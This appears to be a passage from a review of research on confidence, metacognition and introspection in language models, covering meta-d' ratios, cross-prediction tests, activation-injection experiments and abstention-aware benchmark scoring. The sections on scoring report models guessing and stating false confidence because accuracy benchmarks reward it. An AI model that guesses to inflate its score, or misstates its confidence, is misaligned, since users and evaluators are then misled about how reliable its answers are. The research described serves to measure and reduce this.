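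In this theory, an ideal observer bases its confidence on the same evidence as its answer, with none lost. The further the evidence lies from the cut-off, the more confident the observer is. Its errors mostly come from evidence near the cut-off, so they tend to get low ratings. For any value of d', the theory predicts how an ideal observer would distribute its ratings over right and wrong answers. If the observer has no bias towards either answer and rates on a fine scale, the area under its curve is about 0.66 when d' is 1, 0.80 when d' is 2, and 0.90 when d' is 3.

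Meta-d' reverses this calculation. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the ratings that the real system gave. Suppose a system has a d' of 3 but its ratings give an area of only 0.80. An ideal observer with a d' of 2 would have done as well, so the system's meta-d' is 2. Researchers fit the whole pattern of ratings, not just the area, but the principle is the same. Dividing one number by the other gives the final measure, which researchers call metacognitive efficiency:

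Ratio = meta-d' / d' = 2 / 3 = 0.67

A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers. A lower ratio suggests that some of that evidence was lost before the rating, and a higher one is possible if the system gets more information between answering and rating.

### Three models, three tasks

Servajean and Servajean applied the method to GPT-5 and models from DeepSeek and Mistral. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The sentiment task had 20,000 sentences per model and the others 10,000.

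| Task | Model | d' | meta-d' | Ratio | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
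| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

GPT-5's area falls from 0.87 on sentiment to 0.73 on speech or writing, but its ratio hardly changes, so the drop comes mostly from the harder task rather than from worse judgment of its own answers. The two measures can also rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek's area on sentiment is higher than Mistral's on speech or writing (0.80 against 0.67), but its ratio is lower (0.69 against 0.77). These results differ in both model and task. When Servajean and Servajean compared different models on the same task, the area and the ratio mostly led to the same conclusions.

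All nine ratios are below 1, so every model's confidence left out something that had influenced its answers. The higher ratios may still overstate how well the models judged their own answers. Rahnev warns that mixing easy and hard items inflates scores of this kind, and advises researchers to use a single level of difficulty. Psychologists can do that by fixing the contrast of an image. Ordinary sentences vary in difficulty, so a model would score higher merely by noticing which ones were ambiguous.

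A good ratio also doesn't guarantee useful ratings. Mistral had a ratio of 0.69 on the missing-word task but an area of only 0.55, so its ratings were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The task was hard for Mistral, which limited how informative any rating could be. Mistral also gave many answers the same rating, and ties pull the area towards 0.5. The ratio is better for comparing self-monitoring across tasks, but the area for a particular task is more useful to someone deciding which of its answers to check.

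Estimating the ratio also takes a lot of data. Even with 10,000 sentences, the 95 per cent interval for Mistral's 0.69 runs from 0.58 to 0.81. A benchmark with a few hundred questions could not reliably rank models whose ratios differ by 0.1.

### Questions without two possible answers

Signal detection theory doesn't fit well with most of what people ask AI systems for, such as a summary, a database query or a diagnosis. If someone asks who wrote a novel, for example, there is no second category from which to calculate a false-alarm rate, and the possible answers don't lie along a single scale.

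Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to turn the task into a choice between two answers, for example by reducing a multiple-choice question to two options. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Guoqing Wang and colleagues that did this, though choosing between two authors is easier than naming one. The other is to keep the free-form answers, label each one "correct" or "incorrect", and treat those labels as the two categories. Servajean and Servajean caution that this may break the formula's assumptions, and some researchers refuse to do it. Unlike "positive" and "negative", which are properties of the sentence, these labels depend on the system's own answers.

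Testers can use the area under the curve and the Brier score with open-ended tasks because both require only a confidence level and a right-or-wrong verdict for each answer. Someone still has to decide whether a summary with one wrong date counts as right. Neither measure corrects for difficulty, and Liu and colleagues say that extending the difficulty-corrected measures to open-ended answers is unexplored.

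### What the rating scale changes

Dai and Wang asked six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and varied the scale on which the models stated their confidence. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common ratings made up 78 to 92 per cent of all its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100, meaning absolute certainty, on 68 per cent of the questions, and got 79 per cent of those right.

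The models handled odd scales badly. When the prompt defined 60 as no confidence at all and 100 as certainty, they still gave numbers near the top, as if 60 meant fairly sure. On a scale from 3 to 38, one small model gave a rating well outside the range 21 per cent of the time. A scale from 0 to 20 seemed to work best. It raised GPT-5.2's ratio of meta-d' to d' from 0.92 on the usual scale to 0.95, and raised the ratio for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, from 0.82 to 0.89. The advantage remained when the researchers changed the temperature for these two models, and when they reworded the prompt for GPT-5.2.

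The evidence that ratings cluster is strong, but the case for the 0–20 scale is weaker than it looks. Dai and Wang calculate d' by counting how many right and wrong answers have confidence ratings above a threshold, and they calculate meta-d' from the ratings in much the same way. The standard method calculates d' from the answers alone. Dai and Wang's ratio therefore compares two summaries of the ratings and doesn't correct for the difficulty of the questions. The threshold may also favour some scales. They count a rating as high if it lies above 90 per cent of the range (or 95 per cent, in a second version). At 90 per cent, only a rating of 10 qualifies on the 0–10 scale, while ten different ratings qualify on the 0–100 scale.

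The calibration error also fell on the 0–20 scale for all six models, but most of this improvement may come from the binning, which would make it weak as independent support. On the general knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's error fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that held equal numbers of answers. Maverick's error followed the same pattern. A comparison of two models should at least use the same scale for both and check how many of the scale's values each model uses.

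### Other influences on the score

How confidence is obtained may matter even more than the scale. According to Liu and colleagues, Guoqing Wang and colleagues took confidence from token probabilities and found ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05. In Dai and Wang's experiment, which used the confidence numbers that models stated, the ratios were 0.62 to 0.92. But the gap can't be attributed to the method alone, because the experiments also used different formulas for the ratio, and the first tested small open models on short questions while the second tested mostly larger models. Running both methods on the same answers from the same models would show whether the method makes the difference.

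Liu and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity and efficiency of language models are generally weak to moderate, a less favourable result than those for GPT-5 above. They also report that efficiency can differ between subjects. In one of Cacioli's experiments, a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions had a slightly lower ratio than the original model, and the difference was larger for science than for art or history. Models with similar accuracy or similar calibration errors also had clearly different ratios, and ranking the models by area under the curve gave exactly the reverse of their order by ratio. A metacognition score based on one subject and one formula could therefore be misleading.

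Sha and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, found that long chains of reasoning improved models' answers but made it harder for the models to judge whether those answers were right. Reasoning might be expected to help with both, since it gives a model more chances to notice its own doubts. In some model families, the smallest reasoning model had better sensitivity than the larger ones. Training a small model to imitate a large model's reasoning also impaired its sensitivity. Better performance normally raises sensitivity, so task difficulty can't easily explain a fall. But the experiments used only digit-manipulation tasks, and it isn't clear that the result applies to other work, such as legal research. In Servajean and Servajean's experiments, by contrast, GPT-5 reasoned before answering and its ratios were among the highest.

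### How reliable are the measures in people?

Psychologists have used these measures for much longer than AI researchers have, but have rarely checked how well they work. Rahnev tested seventeen of them on data from about a thousand people, who made simple visual judgments, such as whether a grid contained more Xs or Os, and rated their confidence.

He first made the ratings slightly worse on purpose. For a few per cent of the judgments, he lowered the confidence rating by one point if the person had been right and raised it by one point if they had been wrong. All seventeen scores fell, as they should. In one set of data, altering 2 per cent of the ratings lowered the average meta-d' from 1.14 to 0.98, and altering 6 per cent lowered it to 0.72. This shows that the measures respond to how informative the ratings are. It is weaker evidence that they measure self-monitoring, because ratings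 can be informative for other reasons, for example if someone gives low ratings to blurry pictures.

The ratio of meta-d' to d' removes most of the effect of difficulty but slightly overcorrects, so people score a little lower on easy tasks. It also rises somewhat when people give higher confidence ratings, although in theory it shouldn't. Rahnev found no clearly better measure and still recommends the ratio as the default, preferably alongside others. He warns against assuming that a ratio below 1 means lost information, since mixed difficulty or a shifting standard for what counts as "sure" can also change it.

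The ratio's biggest weakness was repeatability. When Rahnev split each person's judgments into odd and even trials, the two halves agreed well as long as each score used at least 100 trials, but scores from different days agreed poorly. He measured this with a statistic that is 1 if the differences between people stay exactly the same from day to day, and close to 0 if they don't last. For the ratio, it was 0.23 with 100 trials per score and 0.42 with 400. For d', it reached 0.84 with 400 trials, and for people's average confidence it stayed above 0.86 whatever the number of trials. People's general level of confidence is evidently a stable trait, but this ratio can't reliably show who is good at monitoring. The result comes from seventy people doing one task, and Rahnev wants others to repeat it.

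Some of this unreliability shouldn't affect AI systems. A model with fixed weights doesn't get tired or have a bad day, and it can answer 10,000 questions in a row. But testers can vary its prompt, temperature and amount of reasoning, or ask for its confidence in a separate message. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that such choices might change their results. Repeating the test with several different choices would be the closest equivalent to testing a person on another day.

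High accuracy is a problem for both. Rahnev excluded people who were right more than 95 per cent of the time, because a score based on so few errors can be unstable. GPT-5's d' of 3.24 on the sentiment task corresponds to about 95 per cent accuracy under the assumptions of signal detection theory. Servajean and Servajean doubled the number of sentences for that task because the d' values were large. As models improve, testers will need harder questions or far more of them.

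Even a perfectly reliable score for confidence would cover only part of metacognition. In *The future of metacognition research*, Katyal and Fleming (2024) warn that psychologists may have gained precision by neglecting broader questions, such as how people form lasting beliefs about their own abilities. Burnell and colleagues call this metacognitive knowledge in their framework. An assistant might rate each of its database queries accurately and still not know that it is generally bad at writing them, which a manager would want to know before giving it the job.

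## Does accurate confidence show that a model knows itself?

A model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones without knowing anything about itself, because some questions look hard to anyone. Almost every model can name the capital of France, but few can name the mayor of a small Bolivian town in 1907, so a model that doubts its answer about the mayor is usually right to. A teacher who has never met a class can likewise predict which exam questions most pupils will get wrong. Ratings based only on how hard a question looks can therefore score well on both calibration and sensitivity.

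To check whether a model's accurate confidence comes from access to its own state, a tester can have another model make the same predictions. A model with such access should predict its own success better than another model with the same information does. Philosophers call this privileged access, and the comparison is called a cross-prediction test.

### Two models that fail on different questions

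Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Both get the same 40 right and the same 20 wrong. Of the remaining 40, A alone gets 20 right and B alone gets the other 20, so each model is 60 per cent accurate.

One set of ratings comes from a judge of difficulty, who marks the 40 easy questions "sure", the 20 hard ones "unsure" and the rest "fairly sure". The other comes from A itself, on the assumption that A knows itself perfectly. It marks the 60 questions it will get right "sure" and the others "unsure". The table gives the area under the curve for each set of ratings:

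| Source of the ratings | Predicting A, all 100 questions | Predicting B, all 100 questions | Predicting A, the 40 questions on which the models differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of difficulty | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| A with perfect self-knowledge | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The judge's ratings predict B as well as they predict A, and they are no better than chance on the 40 questions where the models differ. A tester who examined only A would mistake the judge's 0.92 for excellent self-monitoring.

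### Twenty models judge what they can answer

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, made this kind of comparison with twenty models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used six benchmarks in general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming, with 421 to 1,000 questions each. Before attempting a question, each model answered yes or no when asked if it could solve it.

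Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If both models know their own abilities, one that says it can answer a question should do better on it than one that says it can't. They measured this with a correlation that is 1 if the more confident model always does better and 0 if confidence and success are unrelated. The average was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics.

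Even these small correlations mostly came from differences in overall ability. A weak model that answers no every time is less confident and less successful than a strong one, even though its answers don't distinguish one question from another. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on five of the six benchmarks.

The exception was a set of school mathematics problems, with an average of 0.072. Some of the models were reasoning models, which are trained to write out steps before answering. When asked whether they could solve a problem, they often solved it. The correlation was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one other model, and wasn't statistically significant in pairs of the same type. Moran and Whiting don't count solving the problem as self-knowledge, which they define as judging one's abilities without using them.

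The models largely agreed about which questions were hard. On general knowledge, a single shared scale of difficulty accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation in their judgments, and the models differed mainly in how hard a question had to look before they said no. The scale predicted only moderately well which questions the models would get wrong. Its correlation with actual difficulty was 0.59 on general knowledge, and fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all the models succeeded, failed or gave the same judgment.

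They also asked a representative model for each benchmark the same yes-or-no question twenty times, and compared how often it said yes with the average opinion of all the models. The group average predicted the model's success better in six of seven comparisons and equally well in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the area under the curve was 0.75 using the group average and 0.62 using the model's own answers. This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems. Averaging many opinions cancels out individual errors, so the group could predict better even if the model had some private knowledge.

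The study is good evidence that these models don't express much self-knowledge when they give a plain yes or no, but it can't show that they have none. A model that is 95 per cent sure and one that is 60 per cent sure may both say yes, so their answers don't record the difference. The general knowledge questions came from a reading test but were asked without its passages, so some may be ambiguous, which would add noise.

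The model's reasoning before each yes or no contained information that was missing from the final answer. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and the reasoning, including how often words such as "maybe", "wait" and "guess" appeared. The classifier predicted success better than the model's own repeated judgments on three of the six benchmarks. On law, its area under the curve was 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the model. However, the classifier had learned from past results, and it reached 0.66 using features of the question alone.

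### An outsider with a good record

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict which exam-style questions it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5 72B to make the same predictions about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6 per cent of the time and Qwen's 78.2 per cent. This near-tie is weak evidence, because Llama answers about 78 per cent of these questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would do about as well. But Xiao and colleagues also found no advantage for self-prediction in other versions of the experiment, including some without training. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because it had more knowledge of the subjects.

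They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. It predicted a model's success better than versions trained on that model's records alone, and far better than Llama 3 70B's own confidence did. If a user tolerated errors in 5 per cent of accepted answers, they could accept 30 per cent more answers by relying on the small model than by relying on Llama's confidence. The small model did less well on unfamiliar datasets, but adjusting its scores with a small sample of new questions corrected much of the problem.

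Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for private knowledge inside the models instead. While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's activations whether that model would answer a question correctly. They trained other probes to predict whether the first model would answer correctly from the activations of different models reading the same question.

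The two models in a pair either both succeeded or both failed on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones. Over all the questions, a model's own activations seldom predicted its success better than another model's did. On the questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, a model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, but not in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends on what a particular model remembers, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem can be judged from the problem itself.

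The advantage was small, closing only about 5 per cent of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. Figures from a version of the experiment with a larger model imply that even the probe on a model's own activations had an area of about 0.5 to 0.57 on the disputed factual questions, averaged over the layers. The models therefore seem to have a weak private signal about their factual memory, but the experiment doesn't show that they use it when they state their confidence.

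### Predicting behaviour

The best-known evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of their response to a prompt, or whether they would choose the option that makes more money. The models couldn't write out the response first.

Without training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour, then tested everyone on unfamiliar datasets:

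| Predictor | Accuracy in predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy in predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

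In another experiment, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a thousand responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed GPT-4o's behaviour, but they gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions still matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about its old behaviour.

The researchers suspect that the models simulate their own response internally. Given a sentence beginning "Near the summits of Mount", a model might work out that it would continue with "Fuji" and then take the second letter, "u". This would explain why the models failed when the response was long, as when they had to predict the main character of a story they would write. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?"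 Llama was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself better than other models can without looking inward, because it resembles itself most closely. Identical twins might guess each other's choices in much the same way. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English, then compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict.

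This shows that GPT-4o and Llama are too different from each other to make an ideal comparison, but it doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models also did poorly before training. The experiment with changed behaviour partly addresses the objection, because the original GPT-4o is very similar to the changed version. A stronger test would train a nearly identical model to predict the changed model's behaviour.

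### Do these results conflict?

A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia may correctly predict that it will answer "Sydney", and that the second letter will be "y", without suspecting that the answer is wrong. Predicting behaviour requires access only to what the model will do, while predicting correctness also requires some sign of whether its belief is true. Binder and colleagues draw this distinction, and describe knowing what one knows as a variant of their task in which the model can't directly check the result.

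The results are therefore compatible. The studies also define self-knowledge differently, so the same ability could count as self-knowledge in one and not in the other. Moran and Whiting exclude judgments that a model reaches by attempting the task, while the internal simulation that Binder and colleagues propose would be an unseen attempt.

Predicting a letter is also very different from describing oneself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared the self-descriptions of twelve models on nine benchmarks with a baseline from other models' behaviour. It concludes that the descriptions are generic and finds no sign that more capable models describe themselves better. In *The Quine Test* (2026), models wrote descriptions of themselves and of each other from the same 90 recorded choices. The self-written descriptions scored 0.78 for predicting the described model's choices, and those by other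 models scored 0.77, a difference that chance could explain.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Models that report little self-knowledge might be trained to report more. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict how likely they were to answer multiple-choice questions correctly. They used five datasets, all versions of three collections on science, medicine and arithmetic, and tested the models on topics left out of training.

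Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Some of this improvement may come from the change in measurement rather than from the models learning something new, because the first figure uses numbers that the models wrote, while the second uses a probe that reads their activations.

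To find out what the models had learned, Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with accuracy and with output consistency, which is how strongly a model favours one option, right or wrong:

Consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.97 and Canberra, Melbourne and Perth 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy is only 0.01, the probability it gives to the right option, Canberra.

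On medical questions from unfamiliar specialities, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. In arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Across all the models, confidence followed accuracy more closely on questions similar to the training data and consistency more closely on less similar questions.

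Yax and colleagues call the use of consistency "first-person" metacognition because it draws on the model's own state. They liken the knowledge of accuracy near the training data to a "third-person" view, in which the model has learned its record on certain topics as an outside observer could. When they read the activations halfway through the model, the link with consistency remained, but the more exact knowledge of accuracy largely disappeared. The model therefore computes something like consistency well before its final output.

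This separates a signal about the model's state from a learned record, but it doesn't show whether the signal is private to the model. Popular misconceptions could make many models consistently wrong on the same questions, and the main experiments don't test whether another model's consistency would predict the model's success equally well. The results also suggest a limit on what training can do, because a model that holds a false belief as firmly as a true one may have no internal sign of the error.

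In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained small models by making random changes to a model's weights, testing each altered copy, and moving the weights towards the copies that did best. Each copy answered a factual question and, in a separate conversation, said whether it knew the answer. It got one point if the answer was right and another if its claim to know or not know matched the result. A copy couldn't gain by failing on purpose and saying it didn't know, because that scored only one point, while a right answer that it claimed to know scored two.

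They measured success with a version of d' that compares right answers with wrong ones:

Type 2 d' = z(share of right answers it claimed to know) − z(share of wrong answers it claimed to know)

A model that always claims to know the answer, or never does, gets a score near zero because its claims don't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched the correctness of its answers 90.7 per cent of the time, but always claiming to know would have matched 92.7 per cent of the time, because it answered that share of the questions correctly. Its type 2 d' was 0.68, the lowest of the three commercial models.

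Training raised the score of every small model. Qwen2.5 3B went from 0.29 to 1.02, above GPT-5.2's 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.95. The 3B model's accuracy also rose from 36 to 51 per cent, which could account for some of its gain. Higher accuracy doesn't explain the gain of the 1.5B version, which went from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell slightly.

The models might have learned only to recognise familiar subjects. To check this, Park and colleagues first taught the 1.5B model the answers to half of a set of questions about invented events. They then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia only. Its score on the invented questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, so the skill carried over to facts it couldn't have met before the experiment. This controls well for a subject's general fame or difficulty, but the questions the model had studied may still have seemed more familiar than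 the others. It is debatable whether that familiarity counts as self-knowledge or a surface cue, since an outsider who hadn't seen the training data wouldn't recognise the studied questions.

### Changing a model's internal state

When a model's report about itself matches its behaviour, the match may come from clues in the text. Researchers can rule this out by changing the model's activations while keeping the text the same. If the report changes too, the cause must be inside the model. The researchers also know what the correct report is, because they created the internal state.

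Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. In one example, he recorded the model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a comparison prompt. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this.

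The wording of the question matters. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" because that word has become more likely. Saying whether it notices anything unusual requires a further step, although Lindsey acknowledges that a correct answer is only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time, even at the best layer and injection strength.

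In another experiment, which didn't ask the model to look inward, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally, the model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the response, the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible conversation was the same both times, so someone reading it couldn't have predicted the difference.

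Experiments on open models suggest that a model's reports can understate what it detects. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied any injection, even though its middle layers carried clear signs of it. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, and false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced part of the process. Early features respond to the injection and suppress later features that would otherwise produce a "no". Models that had only learned to predict text lacked this circuit, so later training seems to create it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that much smaller models can also learn to detect injections reliably.

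Detecting a change is easier than identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) scores the two separately in tens of thousands of trials on Qwen and Llama models, because a model may claim to detect something but name the wrong concept. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the signal carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected, about a third of the 3.17 bits needed to identify the concept perfectly.

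These experiments provide the best evidence that a model's report can depend on its internal state. They are weaker evidence about confidence, because a model might detect an artificial disturbance, such as a planted concept, without being able to detect that it lacks a fact. An equivalent test for confidence would weaken a model's memory of a particular fact without changing the question about it, then check whether the model's confidence falls on that question and stays the same on others.

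### Does the mechanism matter?

Some researchers accept a report as introspection if the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Others also require privileged access, meaning that the model can learn about the state in a way an outside observer can't. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) traces the disagreement to an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan, in which a model correctly reported its own temperature setting. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a later experiment by Song and others that challenged this result. A model asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, because it was judging the style of its text, as any reader could.

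Someone who only wants to know which answers to check may not care where a good prediction comes from. For that purpose, Xiao and colleagues' small outside model would be more useful than Llama's own confidence, and a reasoning model that solves a problem before rating itself may be an excellent guide. Park and colleagues agree that judging difficulty can make answers more reliable, but they don't accept it as evidence of self-knowledge. Burnell and colleagues' definition of metacognition is closer to this stricter view because it requires knowledge of one's own processes.

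How a model arrives at its confidence matters more when conditions change. A predictor that relies on a model's past record needs a new one when the model or subject changes. Consistency transferred better in Yax and colleagues' experiments, but it misses errors that a model repeats. Knowing which signal a model uses therefore helps a developer predict when its confidence will be unreliable.

This distinction matters even for familiar questions if a company sends each one to the most confident of several models. If every model's confidence reflects only how hard the question looks, the company will usually choose whichever model tends to report the highest confidence. To choose well, the company needs confidence that reflects what each model knows and the others don't, which the cross-prediction test measures.

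## Do systems act on what they know about their own performance?

Accurate confidence is of little use if a system doesn't act on it. Nelson and Narens's 1990 framework divides a thinking system into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which supervises it. Monitoring carries information about the task up to the meta-level, and control carries instructions back down, such as to recheck a database query or not to send the result. Because these flows are separate, one can fail while the other works.

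In 1996, the psychologists Koriat and Goldsmith tested this idea in an experiment. People answered questions, then decided whether to volunteer or withhold each answer, and the researchers checked how well those decisions matched the answers' accuracy. Tests of AI systems now use similar choices, such as declining to answer or passing a question to someone else.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

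Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a system can never gain by admitting ignorance under this scoring. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, but no chance if it says it doesn't know. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but possibly less than it gives a "fair" answer that contains made-up facts.

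They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t, and scoring its response like this:

- Right answer: 1
- "I don't know": 0
- Wrong answer: −t / (1 − t)

If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t). This is zero when p equals t, so answering improves the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3.) If a model is 60 per cent sure, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80 per cent, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer.

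The penalty can reverse a ranking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran two of OpenAI's small models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column applies a penalty of 1 to their figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
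| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

On accuracy, o4-mini wins by 4.6 points, although it makes almost four times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still invent facts partly because developers choose models and training methods by their accuracy scores. Accuracy scoring rewards guessing because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, while a lucky guess earns credit. The effect on finished models is less certain, because the experiments compare scoring rules without training a model under each rule to see which one invents more. Three of the four researchers have worked for OpenAI, which might have an interest in blaming the benchmarks.

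### Benchmarks that count abstentions

SimpleQA records right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, although developers often publish only the accuracy. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score", which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent confident. Another benchmark, AA-Omniscience, reports a "hallucination rate" alongside accuracy. The website Live in the Future gives rates of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and newer models have replaced all three. The rate is presumably the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. It can't be a share of all questions, because GPT-5.5's rate and its accuracy of 57 per cent add up to more than 100 per cent.

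Some benchmarks instead report calibration, which measures only monitoring. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that got every question wrong and stated zero confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

In February 2026, they ran four larger models on SimpleQA. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and says "I don't know" if they don't. These percentages follow from their published scores:

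| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removes about two thirds of the errors for the first three models and a third for Opus. Disagreement between a model's answers therefore contained information about its errors that the model hadn't used on its own. Every model also loses some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

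The researchers then repeated the test with the scoring rule in the prompt. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75 per cent of a model's answers were right, even though the scoring rule made answering worthwhile only when an answer was more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

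### Keep or withdraw

The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, which Cacioli published in April 2026, asks for the decision after the answer, as Koriat and Goldsmith did. It has 524 items in six tasks:

| Task | Items | Example of what the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 98 | Infers from invented objects which features define a category |
| Metacognition | 90 | Judges a claim true or false and rates its confidence |
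| Social cognition | 116 | Works out what a speaker implied or what someone falsely believes |
| Attention | 60 | Interprets an ambiguous passage after a misleading or helpful context |
| Executive functions | 88 | Says whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger |
| Seeking help | 72 | Chooses to answer, ask for a hint or decline |

In the first five tasks, the model answers and then makes two choices: to keep or withdraw the answer, and to bet or not bet that it is right. The main measure is the difference between two withdrawal rates:

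Withdrawal difference = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

A model that withdraws 40 per cent of its wrong answers and 5 per cent of its right ones scores 35 points. A model that keeps all its answers or withdraws them all scores zero.

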